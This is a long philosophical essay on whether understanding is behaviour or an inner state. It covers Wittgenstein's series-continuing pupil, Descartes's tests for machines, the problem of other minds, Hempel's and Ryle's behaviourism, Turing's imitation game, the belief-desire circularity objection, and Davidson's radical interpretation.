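# Whether behaviour is enough for understanding, or a mind must lie behind it

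## The question and the terms needed to ask it

People judge whether others understand something from what they say and do. A teacher looks at a child's sums and concludes that the child understands subtraction. A tourist asks a stranger a question, gets a sensible answer and concludes that the stranger understood. Philosophers of mind disagree about what understanding is in such cases. Some hold that it is the behaviour itself, or a disposition to behave that way. Others hold that it is a state inside the person, which causes the behaviour and could in principle be missing while the behaviour stayed the same. A third group thinks that both sides leave too much out when they describe the behaviour, and that the understanding can be seen in the behaviour once it is properly described.

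A teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 on a board. A pupil watches for a while, says "Now I understand", and carries on with 10, 12, 14. If he is right, what makes it true that he understands?

The case combines examples from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the source of much of the later discussion. Wittgenstein considered the obvious answers and found a problem with each. The numbers on the board cannot settle the matter, because nobody can say how many would be enough and any finite run of numbers fits more than one rule. He imagined a pupil who does well at "+2" in every exercise up to 1000 and then writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way.

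It is hard to identify the understanding with anything that happened in the pupil at the moment he spoke. Wittgenstein described someone who watches the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 being written down and exclaims that he can go on. The formula n² + n − 1 may have come to him, or he may have noticed that the differences run 4, 6, 8, 10. He may have felt something like a quick intake of breath, or felt nothing and simply carried on. None of these has to happen for him to understand the series, and the formula could occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it.

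Most people will want to say that understanding is a lasting state that produces the right numbers. Wittgenstein imagined an objector who holds this view and says that writing out the numbers is only *applying* one's understanding. Wittgenstein replied that we are probably picturing something like an algebraic formula inside the pupil, but people can apply a formula in more than one way, so we would still have to ask how the pupil applies it. He suggested looking at the circumstances instead. The pupil has learnt arithmetic and has worked with such series before, and this background justifies us in saying that he can go on.

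### What understanding is, and how we tell

A critic may object to the word "justified", complaining that Wittgenstein began by asking what the pupil's understanding consists in and ended by saying what entitles the teacher to ascribe it. The first question concerns constitution, and the second concerns evidence.

Evidence of understanding can be different from understanding itself. Astronomers know that there is helium in the sun from lines in the sun's light, but helium does not consist of lines in light. Similarly, someone can hold that a pupil's behaviour is the only evidence we ever have of his understanding, but deny that the behaviour is the understanding. Conversely, someone who thinks that understanding the series just is being ready to continue it might still accept a school certificate, or one day a brain scan, as evidence that the pupil is ready.

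How we tell whether someone understands is a separate question from what understanding is, so even if behaviour is all we have to go on, understanding may be more than behaviour. Pupils sometimes bluff, but that doesn't prove that understanding can't be a matter of behaviour. A teacher can usually expose a bluff by asking for more, and a philosopher who identifies understanding with behaviour means behaviour over the long run, not a few correct answers.

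### Descartes's two tests

The idea that a mind lies behind behaviour owes much of its modern form to the French philosopher René Descartes, who treated behaviour as evidence of a mind rather than as the mind itself. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he asked how one could tell a human being from a machine built to look and act like one. He thought we could not tell a mechanical ape from a real one, but that two tests would expose a mechanical human being.

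One test is flexible speech. Descartes accepted that a machine could utter words, even words that fit what happens to it, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out that it is hurt when you touch it in another. But he denied that any machine could keep arranging words in new ways to give a fitting answer to whatever people say in its presence, as even the dullest people can.

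The other test is general competence. Machines might do many things as well as we do or better, as a clock does in keeping time. But they would fail at other things, and those failures would show that they had been acting from the arrangement of their parts and not from knowledge. Descartes argued that reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion, whereas a bodily part needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. He therefore thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to contain enough arrangements to handle every situation in life.

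Conduct is important here, but only as evidence of thought. Parrots pronounce words without showing that they understand them, while people born deaf, who cannot speak, show that they think by inventing signs. Descartes made the point most clearly in a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Descartes on the significance of language*. He wrote that the only outward actions that can show an observer that a body "contains a soul with thoughts" are words or other signs that are relevant to the topic and do not express a passion. The speech of mad people meets this test because it is relevant even when it is not reasonable. A magpie that has learnt to greet its mistress does not meet it, because the greeting only expresses the bird's hope of a titbit.

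Descartes's inference from talk to thought depends on a premise about engineering, that no arrangement of parts could produce behaviour as flexible as ours. Without that premise, a machine that answered aptly on every topic might have reason, or it might show that apt answers do not require reason, and his two tests would not settle which. Alan Turing's conversational test of 1950 concerns such a machine, which Descartes expected would never exist.

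### The problem of other minds

If the mind lies behind behaviour, we believe more about other people than we can see. In the *Second Meditation* (1641), Descartes looked out of a window at men crossing a square and remarked that he saw only hats and coats, "which could conceal automatons". He judged, rather than saw, that they were men. He thought he knew his own mind better than any physical object.

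This contrast gives rise to the problem of other minds, which is how anyone can know that other people think and feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes everyday doubts, such as whether a pupil is bluffing, from the radical doubt that everybody else might be an automaton. John Stuart Mill answered the radical doubt by analogy. He observed that his own feelings follow on states of his body and lead to certain outward acts. Since other people have bodies like his and act in similar ways, he concluded that they have feelings too. Critics replied that nobody could check the conclusion even in principle and that the argument generalises from a single case. Norman Malcolm, a follower of Wittgenstein, rejected its starting assumption that we learn what thoughts and feelings are by looking into ourselves.

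Many philosophers now prefer an inference to the best explanation. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we have the same sort of reason to believe in other minds as physicists have to believe in electrons. Minds explain what people do, and the rival explanations, such as God controlling everyone else's movements, are far less plausible. The argument does not depend on others being like oneself, so it can apply to animals whose behaviour is unlike ours. Like Mill's argument, however, it treats the mind as a hidden cause.

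Wittgenstein had proposed that behaviour is a *criterion* of mind, not a symptom of it. Doctors discover by observation that a symptom goes with a disease, but nobody had to discover that continuing a series correctly counts in favour of having understood it. A person who did not know this would not know what we mean by "understand". Wittgenstein's followers have had difficulty explaining how a criterion can be neither inductive evidence nor logical proof. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor objected in 1965 that we can also justify a claim by the simplicity and predictive success of a whole system of explanation, as physicists do with particles they cannot observe. A child who learns to talk about beliefs may be learning to explain people in this way. John McDowell, discussed in a later section, answers the sceptic by denying that we see mere behaviour with the mind hidden behind it.

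The appeal to criteria ties evidence more closely to meaning than the helium example suggests, but it does not show that understanding the series is the same as continuing it.

### Two senses of "behaviour" and three of "inner"

Much of this argument depends on two words that writers use in different senses. One is "behaviour", which may mean *mere movement*, what a body does as a physicist would describe it, in terms of position, speed and force. It may also mean *action*, what an agent does, described in terms of meaning or purpose, such as writing a number, greeting a neighbour or signing a lease.

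"Behaviour" can mean either bodily movement or action, and the same movement can occur with or without the action. Wittgenstein's teacher begins by guiding the pupil's hand through the digits. The hand may move exactly as it will next week, when the pupil writes the numbers himself, but he is not yet continuing a series. Later he can perform the same action by writing "10" in chalk, typing it or saying it aloud, though these movements have little in common physically. The claim that understanding consists in behaviour is therefore bold if "behaviour" means mere movement, but much less so if it means action, because to describe the pupil as continuing the series is already to describe him as doing something with a point to it.

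In *Embodiment for Non-Cartesians*, Lemmen (1996) argues that the notion of "mere behaviour" makes sense only to someone who has already separated the mind from the body, as Descartes did. He holds that the meaning of a gesture is in the gesture, not in a mental realm behind it. His claim about the notion of mere behaviour goes too far, since anyone can measure the path of a hand without having a theory of the mind. But the further claim that the path of the hand is all we ever see does need an argument.

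"Inner" has at least three senses. It may mean *conscious and private*, like the pupil's flash of relief or the formula that runs through his head. Descartes thought he knew his own mind, in this sense, better than anything else. It may also mean a *causal mechanism*, such as the nerve cells in the pupil or the wheels in a clock. A mechanism is not private, since a surgeon or a watchmaker can look at it. Wittgenstein remarked that if knowing the alphabet is a state of such an apparatus, there ought to be two ways to establish that the state is present, one from how the apparatus is built and one from what it does, though teachers have to rely on the second.

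Lastly, "inner" may mean a *state with content*, such as the belief that each number is two greater than the one before. A state can be inner in one of these senses and not in another. The mechanism that keeps the pupil's heart beating is inside him but has no content. And when he is asleep, he still believes that eight and two make ten, although he isn't consciously thinking it.

### Intentionality and dispositions

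Philosophers call the possession of content *intentionality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent or stand for them. Intentions to act have intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century, held that all mental states have it and that nothing else does. He found it an odd relation because a mental state can be about something that doesn't exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, for example, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists.

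The pupil's belief is about numbers, which may not be anywhere in space or time. The numeral on the board is also about a number, and a natural explanation is that it gets its meaning from people who use it to convey their thoughts. But this doesn't explain how the thoughts get their meaning. A belief seems to be a local state of one person, yet it would not be that belief unless it were about something else, possibly very remote. The hardest question for anyone who wants to locate the pupil's understanding inside him is how a state there could be about something else.

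The other technical term is *disposition*, a standing tendency to act in certain ways under certain conditions. A glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. The pupil still understands the series while he is at lunch, and Wittgenstein similarly asked whether a person knows how to play chess all the time or only while making a move. These examples suggest that understanding may be a disposition too. Philosophers of mind have applied the idea to belief. *Dispositions* (Mumford 1998) reports an account on which someone who believes a thing has a tendency to act fittingly when the occasion arises.

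The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, among others, explained dispositions with a conditional: a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard counterexamples, and pupils who fit them are easy to find.

- *Masking.* A fragile glass in thick packing would not break if struck. A pupil who understands the series might freeze if the headmaster asked him for the next number.
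- *Mimicking.* A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would come apart when struck if somebody who hated the sound rushed over and tore it up. A pupil who understands nothing might give the right number because a friend would whisper it.
- *Finking.* A dead wire may be attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A pupil may not have the rule yet, and get it the moment the teacher asks.

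Some defenders of the conditional write the exceptions into condition C, so that the test is how the pupil would go on with no headmaster and no friend in the room. David Lewis, responding to finks, instead required the thing to have some intrinsic property that, if it lasted long enough, would cause M together with C. His amendment makes something inner, in the mechanical sense, part of the account of dispositions themselves. We can then reasonably ask whether the pupil's understanding is the tendency to go on correctly or the structure in him that explains the tendency.

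### Four views

*Philosophical behaviourists* hold that the pupil's understanding consists in what he does and is disposed to do, such as continuing correctly past 1000, fixing a slip or explaining the rule to a friend. Something in his brain no doubt makes this possible, but in their view that is not what "understanding" means. *Interpretationists* hold that he has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best way to make sense of his conduct as a whole. They accept states with content, but locate them in the pattern of what he does and not in some part of him. *Representationalists* hold that his understanding is an inner state that carries content and causes him to write what he writes, so the numbers on the board are only evidence of it. McDowell holds that the meaning is in the pupil's action itself, where other people can see it, and that we lose sight of it only when we redescribe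 the action as mere movement.

A representationalist, unlike a behaviourist, can allow that two pupils might match in everything they do and would do while only one of them understands. The views also differ over what would follow if brain scientists found that our pupil had never added two to anything, and had been reading his answers off an enormous stored list. A representationalist might see a reason to take back the teacher's verdict, while a behaviourist would see only a curious fact about how this pupil does it. An interpretationist would ask whether the rest of his conduct still makes sense given the beliefs we had ascribed to him. The disagreement with McDowell starts earlier, over whether we can say what the pupil did at all without using words like "write" and "continue", and so over whether a science limited to position, speed and force could find his understanding in his hand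 or his brain.

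## The behaviourist view that understanding consists in what one does

Behaviourism is both a method in psychology and a thesis in philosophy, and many people have held one without the other. The American psychologist John B. Watson launched the method in 1913. Psychologists at the time tried to study consciousness experimentally by asking people to look into their own minds and report what they found. Watson wanted to study what people and animals do instead. B. F. Skinner later excluded inner physiological processes as well, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever while a light is on becomes more likely to press the lever the next time the light comes on. Skinner explained the pressing by the rat's history of rewards. He did not deny that inner states exist, but he thought they were irrelevant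 to the explanation.

This is advice about what to measure and how to explain it. A psychologist could follow it in the laboratory and still believe that people have immaterial souls. The philosophical thesis is about what we mean when we say that someone understands or believes something, and a philosopher who accepts it can be as curious about brains as anyone else. Noam Chomsky's attack on Skinner, discussed two sections later, was aimed at the psychology.

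### Hempel's translation

Carl Hempel gave the philosophical thesis its boldest form in a 1935 essay, "The Logical Analysis of Psychology". He was a logical positivist, and the positivists held that the meaning of a scientific statement lies in the observations that would verify it. His model was physics. When a physicist says that the temperature in part of a laboratory is 23.4 degrees, this is shorthand for saying that the mercury in a thermometer there would stand at a certain mark, that an alcohol thermometer would agree, and so on. In his view, "temperature" has no meaning beyond such tests. He claimed that psychology works the same way, and that every meaningful psychological statement is "translatable into statements that do not involve psychological concepts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*).

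His example was "Paul has a toothache". Among the tests he listed are that Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, that he utters the words "I have a toothache" when someone asks what is the matter, and that a dentist finds a decayed tooth with exposed pulp. Hempel also included changes in Paul's blood pressure and events in his nervous system, so his tests are physical but go well beyond outward behaviour. The sentence about Paul abbreviates all of these test sentences. If every test comes out positive, there is no further question whether Paul really has a toothache. (Hilary Putnam's imaginary people who feel pain but never show it, discussed in a later section, were a reply to behaviourists.)

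We can try the same translation on the pupil who says he understands the series 2, 4, 6, 8. If someone gives him chalk and makes the sounds "go on", his hand will trace the shape "10" and then the shape "12". If someone writes "1000", he will trace "1002". But the list has no end, since he can continue the series through movements that have little in common physically. We know how to extend the list only because we know that each item is a way of continuing the series. Paul's reply to the question is also a sign of toothache only if he understood the question and wanted to answer honestly, so the translation still contains two psychological conditions. Hempel later gave up the claim that such translations are possible, even for the theoretical terms of physics.

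### Ryle and the category mistake

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) wanted to attack Descartes's picture of the mind, not to translate talk about minds into physics. On that picture, each of us lives through two histories, one public and bodily, the other private and mental. Ryle called this, "with deliberate abusiveness", the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine. He thought it rested on a *category mistake*, meaning that it treats facts of one logical type as if they belonged to another.

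Ryle thought that philosophers who look for the mind behind intelligent conduct make the same mistake as a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the University is. The visitor assumes that the University is another building, when it is only the way in which everything he has seen is organised. Someone watching cricket for the first time might similarly ask which player is responsible for the team spirit. But team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players bowl, bat and field, not a separate task that one of them performs.

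These examples illustrate the claim without proving it, since a follower of Descartes will say that a mind is not like a university. Ryle also argued that if intelligence were a hidden cause of what people say and do, nobody could ever have checked whether a given remark had the right cause, and so nobody could have learnt to tell sensible remarks from silly ones. Yet people could do this long before Descartes offered his theory. The argument works against a cause that is hidden in principle, but less well against one that is merely unknown. People could tell gold from brass long before anyone knew that gold is the element with 79 protons in its nucleus.

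### The regress

Ryle's best-known argument concerns the difference between *knowing that* something is so and *knowing how* to do something. A person can know a great many truths about chess and play it badly. Ryle thought that philosophers had tried to explain the skill by the truths. According to what he called the "intellectualist legend", a person acts intelligently by first considering a suitable rule and then putting it into practice. He argued that this leads to an infinite regress, which we can follow with a chess player:

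1. Suppose that her move is intelligent only because she first considered a suitable maxim, such as "bring your knights out early".
2. Considering a maxim is something she can do well or badly. There are thousands of maxims, and she might have thought of one that does not apply, or of a recipe for soup.
3. So her considering must be intelligent too. By the first step, it can be intelligent only if she first considered how to pick a maxim.
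4. She can do that well or badly as well, so she must consider something else before it, and she never gets round to moving.

Having the right maxim in mind is also not enough, because maxims are general and the player has to see how this one fits the position on the board. A soldier does not become a shrewd general by agreeing with everything Clausewitz wrote about strategy. Likewise, the formula was no use to Wittgenstein's pupil unless he could apply it.

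We must, then, perform some intelligent acts without first consulting a rule, but knowledge of truths may still guide them. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that someone who knows that a door opens when you turn the knob can use this knowledge simply by turning the knob, without saying anything to himself. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson drew on his point in 2001 when they argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* complains that the recent debate misunderstands Ryle, partly because it overlooks his hostility to the idea of propositions that a mind could contain. That may be right about Ryle, but Ginet's point still stands. The regress refutes the view that intelligence always comes from a separate act of thinking beforehand, and someone who believes in inner states need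 not hold that view.

### Many-track dispositions

If the player's intelligence doesn't come from a prior act, what distinguishes her good move from a lucky one? Ryle accepted that there may be no visible difference. A drunk may stumble on the one move that ruins his opponent's plan, and a boy who is daydreaming about cricket may give the same right answer to a sum as a boy who is working it out. Ryle also accepted that we have to look beyond the single performance, but he thought we should look at what else the person can and would do, not at a second performance inside him. If a soldier hits the bull's eye by skill, he can get near it again when the wind strengthens, and his next shots will creep closer if one goes wide. He can probably tell his neighbour how much to allow for the wind. A few such facts are usually enough to show whether the shot was skill or luck.

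Skill is therefore a disposition, but brittleness is a poor model for it, because brittle things all do much the same when struck. Ryle called dispositions like brittleness "single-track" and thought that most of the interesting mental ones can show themselves in indefinitely many ways. Jane Austen needed a whole novel to show what sort of pride Elizabeth Bennet had, because there was no one thing that Elizabeth tended to do. Ryle treated belief in the same way. If a skater keeps telling us that the ice will hold but stays near the edge, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the lifebelts, his behaviour shows that he has doubts.

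Ryle holds that understanding is "part of knowing how". Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that knowledge when he ties one, spots a beginner's mistake, applauds when the beginner gets it right, or works out from a bad knot what went wrong. He uses the same competence when he watches another person tie the knot and follows what she is doing. He need not be as good at tying it as she is, just as a good drama critic may be a poor actor, and he need not be able to explain it in words. Even misunderstanding takes some competence, because only someone who knows some Russian can misinterpret a Russian sentence.

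On this account, the pupil understands the series if he is able and ready to do an open-ended range of things, such as continue it past 1000, notice when a classmate skips a number, and start again from 7 if the teacher asks. This explains why the teacher doesn't ask for one particular proof of understanding.

### Whether Ryle was a behaviourist

All of these describe actions, not mere movements. Ryle gave the example of a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, after much rehearsal and where the children can see him. The audience admires his visible tumbling, not a hidden performance in his head. But it admires the tumbling as an exercise of skill, and a camera could not record the skill separately. Ryle said that tripping on purpose is one process that is both bodily and mental. He also said that the terms a physicist or physiologist would use for a person's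 actions do not exhaust the terms his teachers would use, a claim Hempel could not have accepted.

Readers have disagreed ever since about whether to call Ryle a behaviourist. Place (1999) quotes his prediction that people would stigmatise the book as behaviourist. He gave them good reason when he wrote that overt intelligent performances "are not clues to the workings of minds; they are those workings". But he did not doubt that people do sums in their heads, have tunes running through them and keep some of their thoughts to themselves. He denied only that a silent sum is more truly mental than one on paper. Owens (2014) argues on similar grounds that Ryle was no behaviourist, and takes from him an account of mental states as dispositions to think and feel as well as to act.

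The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* rejects the label for another reason: Ryle never looked for definitions. He compared himself to a mapmaker. Just as villagers know their way to the church without being able to draw a map, competent speakers can use words like "careful" and "understand" without being able to say how they are connected. Ryle wanted to describe those connections, not to replace the words with others.

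Ryle was a behaviourist in the sense that matters for the pupil, since he held that understanding consists, for the most part, in what people do and are disposed to do. He was not one in the sense of accepting Hempel's thesis that we can state the facts about minds in physical terms. Lyons (2017), in *Ryle, Gilbert (1900–76)*, notes that Ryle became preoccupied in later life with reflective thinking, because it seemed to escape the kind of analysis he recommended. For example, a man sitting still with his eyes shut, trying to find the rule behind 1, 5, 11, 19, is not doing much that anyone could watch.

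### Turing's replacement for the question

A year after Ryle's book, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that we could make progress without an account of what thinking is. He began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define its terms. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", he wrote, we could settle it with a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He proposed a different question instead.

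Turing described a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being. Typing hides looks and voices, and the interrogator can ask about anything, which makes the game very close to Descartes's test of flexible speech. Descartes was sure that every machine would fail, but Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

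That figure was a forecast about computers, though people often treat it as a pass mark for thinking. Turing did not say that passing is necessary for thought. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet do badly at the game because it was so unlike a human being. Nor did he say that thinking consists in passing. In a BBC discussion in 1952, he said that if he had to define thinking, he could probably say only that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head, and that he did not see why anyone needed a definition.

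Turing did claim that his test is fair. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In ordinary life, he said, we follow the polite convention that everyone thinks. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, and doubted that Jefferson would dismiss good answers as an easy contrivance. He granted that there is something mysterious about consciousness, but did not think we must solve the mystery before we can answer his question.

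This reply is about evidence, so a person could accept all of it and still hold that thinking is an inner process. It becomes behaviourism only if one adds that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity for sensible conversation. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its replies in an enormous list, is a counterexample to that added claim, and a later section returns to it.

### The circle of belief and desire

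In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach separately raised an objection that many philosophers regard as fatal to definitions of mental states in terms of behaviour. Suppose that we try to define Ruth's belief that it is raining. An obvious first attempt is:

Ruth believes that it is raining if and only if she would take an umbrella if she went out.

This fails if Ruth likes getting wet. She may know perfectly well that it is raining and leave the umbrella behind for that very reason. So we add a condition:

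Ruth believes that it is raining if and only if she would take an umbrella if she went out and wanted to stay dry.

Now we need a behavioural definition of wanting to stay dry. The natural suggestion is that Ruth wants to stay dry if she would take an umbrella when she believes that it is raining, but this relies on the belief we were trying to define. The definition also leaves out other beliefs that affect her behaviour. She will not take the umbrella if she thinks it is broken or mistakes it for a walking stick.

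Choosing some other piece of behaviour does not help, because almost any behaviour can go with almost any belief if the person's desires are odd enough. Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who as an old man stood bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market-place as a penance for having once disobeyed his father. Geach supposed that Johnson may have stood there for a while waiting for the shower to start. An observer could recognise this as the behaviour of a man who expects rain only by knowing that he wanted to do penance. Similarly, if Ruth leaves her umbrella at home, she may think it is dry outside and want to stay dry, or think it is wet outside and want to get soaked.

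The same is true of understanding. A sulky pupil who understands the series may write nothing, and a playful one may write 11 to annoy the teacher. If we say that either pupil would write 10 provided he wanted to answer correctly and believed the teacher was still asking about the same series, we have used a desire and a belief to define his understanding.

One reply is to define all the states together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that behaviourists may need to paraphrase a whole swarm of mental terms at once. David Lewis showed around 1970 how this can work, using a technique of the logician Frank Ramsey. We write down everything we ordinarily take to be true about how beliefs, desires, perceptions and actions are connected, and then replace each mental term with a variable. A tiny fragment might read:

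There are states *x* and *y* such that seeing rain tends to put Ruth in *x*, remembering a soaking tends to put her in *y*, and *x* and *y* together tend to make her take an umbrella.

Ruth then believes that it is raining if she is in whatever state plays the part of *x*. ("Sight" and "memory" are also mental terms, and a full version would give them their own variables.) The finished definition contains no mental words, so it is no longer circular. But it now defines the belief causally, as something in Ruth that the rain produces and that helps to produce what she does. This is *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role. A behaviourist who adopts it has conceded a good deal to people who believe in inner states.

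The other reply, which fits what Ryle was doing, is to stop trying to define mental terms in non-mental ones. The circularity is a problem only for someone who wants such a definition. Explaining how "buy" and "sell" are related teaches a person something, even if nobody can define either word without mentioning trade. Ryle's remarks about the skater work in the same way. They assume that the skater does not want himself or his children to drown, and Ryle would not have been embarrassed to say so. But his account leaves open how creatures with beliefs and desires fit into the world that physics describes, a question that Hempel's translation would have answered if it had worked.

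### Whether dispositions explain anything

A teacher who says that a pupil wrote 12 because he understood the series seems to be giving the cause of his answer. But if understanding is a tendency to write such numbers, she seems to have said only that he wrote 12 because he tends to write such numbers. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, regards this as the most telling objection to the behaviourist account. His example is Brad, who behaves jealously with little provocation. We would normally guess that he does so because he feels jealous, not because he is, say, rehearsing for a play. But if his jealousy is simply the tendency to behave this way, it cannot cause that tendency, since nothing causes itself.

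Ryle's answer was that "because" has more than one use. When we say that the glass broke because a stone hit it, we name an event that caused the breaking. We can also say that the glass broke when the stone hit it because it was brittle. Here we identify the breaking as an instance of what that glass would do in general, rather than naming another event. Ryle thought we explain people's actions in much the same way when we mention their skills, motives or beliefs. Such explanations are informative, because if the teacher is right that the pupil wrote 12 because he understood, his answer was not a lucky guess, and she can expect him to write 14 next.

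Critics reply that something in the glass must make it brittle. D. M. Armstrong argued in 1968 that brittleness is the molecular structure that makes the glass break, and that mental states are likewise brain states apt to cause behaviour. Owens disagrees, arguing that ascribing a disposition to something does not pick out any state inside it. Most people who call a glass brittle have no idea what its molecules are doing. Daniel Dennett, who studied with Ryle, makes a similar point about money in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*. A financial genius can know everything worth knowing about bank balances without knowing how the bank's machinery tracks them, though Dennett adds that the mind is not so straightforward.

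It is a good reply to anyone who thinks that we need to know about the brain before we can explain what people do. But it does not deal with a problem that Donald Davidson raised in 1963, that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A pupil who understands the series might be tired and write 12 because his friend whispers it. He has the disposition and gives the right answer, but not because he understands. Ryle said that we have to ask whether the marksman has the skill and also whether he *used* it, and he explained using it as shooting with care and attention. He could say that the tired pupil was not paying attention to the sum. But an attentive pupil might also hear the whisper just before he had worked the answer out, and write down what he heard. He would have written 12 a moment later anyway, and he would have ignored his friend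 if the friend had whispered 13. It is hard to say what was missing except that his understanding did not produce the answer.

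## The interpretationist view that minds are patterns in conduct

Interpretationists agree with Ryle that we find out what people think by making sense of what they do, but they don't try to define any single belief in terms of behaviour. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationists, accepted that one act fits many combinations of belief and desire, as the example of Ruth's umbrella shows. But somebody who watched Ruth for years could rule most of them out. Interpretationists therefore tie behaviour to a person's beliefs and desires as a whole, without trying to replace the words "belief" and "desire" with others.

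### Davidson's radical interpreter

In 1973 Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker from scratch, without a dictionary or a bilingual friend. He took the idea from W. V. Quine, who had imagined a linguist translating the language of an unknown people. *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents* (George 2004) explains that Quine thought meanings consist in our use of words, rather than being something hidden that guides it. If so, there is nothing more to a speaker's meaning than an ideally placed interpreter could find out. Without this premise, Davidson's thought experiment would only concern how we tell what people mean.

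The interpreter cannot begin with a list of the speaker's beliefs, because that would assume half of what she wants to discover. Her evidence, according to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, is which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. Holding a sentence true is already a mental attitude, but she can often recognise it before she knows what the sentence means. Davidson's example was Kurt, who holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. After enough cases like this, she may guess:

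"Es regnet" is true when Kurt says it if and only if it is raining near him at the time.

Kurt might instead be talking about wet streets. But the same words appear in other sentences, and the interpreter needs a theory that gives the truth conditions of every sentence based on a limited stock of words and ways of combining them. A wrong guess about "regnet" will lead the interpreter to misread other sentences that contain it.

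The circumstances that matter are those both people can observe, such as the rain. Quine at first looked to the stimulation of the speaker's nerve endings. George points out that nobody can observe another person's nerve endings when learning a language, and that no two people's are likely to match. Quine himself worried about what we would do when we got to Mars, and he eventually accepted Davidson's position.

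### How charity separates belief from meaning

People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. Davidson imagined a ketch sailing past and a companion admiring the handsome "yawl". The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands. The companion may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, we will probably conclude that he uses the word differently, because that interpretation makes him right about what is in front of him.

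This is an application of the *principle of charity*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into coherence and correspondence. The interpreter should find the speaker's beliefs mostly consistent (coherence) and take him to be mostly right about the things he is responding to (correspondence). Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas note in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that the interpreter can still ascribe a few false beliefs or limited contradictions to him. Davidson didn't regard charity as generosity, because if nearly everything Kurt supposedly believed about rain were false, we would have no reason to think his beliefs were about rain.

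The principle of charity lets the interpreter assume that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true while she works out what his words mean. After hearing the companion describe twenty other boats, she may know how he uses "yawl" and be able to say that he made a mistake about one of them in fog.

Davidson's model for solving two unknowns together came from Frank Ramsey's work on choice in the 1920s. What Ruth chooses depends on how likely she thinks various outcomes are and how much she values them. Suppose that she prefers tea to coffee and doesn't care in itself how a certain bent coin lands. Offer her a bet that pays tea on heads and coffee on tails, and another that pays the reverse. If she is indifferent between the bets, then, writing *p* for the probability she gives to heads and *t* and *c* for the values she puts on tea and coffee:

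*pt* + (1 − *p*)*c* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*t*

This rearranges to (2*p* − 1)(*t* − *c*) = 0. Since she prefers tea, *t* and *c* are different, so *p* must be ½. We now know one of her beliefs without assuming how much she likes tea. We can use the coin to compare the values she puts on other things, and then use those values to measure how likely she thinks rain is. The method would fail if Ruth chose at random, so we must assume she is roughly rational, much as the interpreter assumes Kurt is. Davidson hoped to extend the method to a third unknown, meaning.

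Some indeterminacy remains. Davidson observed that if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent how much someone values three things, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well, because the gaps are still equal. Similarly, two theories of Kurt's speech might both fit all the evidence if they give his words different meanings but make up for it by attributing different beliefs to him. Davidson thought this was no more alarming than water freezing at both 0°C and 32°F.

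### What typed answers leave out

Unlike Kurt's interpreter, who can see the rain, Turing's interrogator sees only typed words. Davidson argued in "Turing's Test" (1990) that this makes the test inadequate. A computer can think only if it means something by its answers, and well-formed sentences may show only a command of syntax. To find out what, if anything, the machine means by "rain", an interpreter has to observe what causes it to use the word in the world they share. Davidson did not require the interpreter to look inside the machine.

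Davidson also thought that a speaker's words have meaning only if the speaker has dealt with objects and other people in the past. For example, a child may say "rain" under a garden sprinkler and be corrected by her father. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, describes two uses that Davidson made of such three-way exchanges. One is to settle what a thought is about. When the child says "rain" and it is raining, the rain, the drops on the window and the light entering her eye all help to cause her remark, but the rain is what she and her father are both responding to. The other is to explain how anyone has the idea that a belief can be true or false whatever the believer thinks. Davidson thought that only creatures that communicate could have this idea. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, argues that his view was historical and social from the start, although many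 readers think it became so only in his later work.

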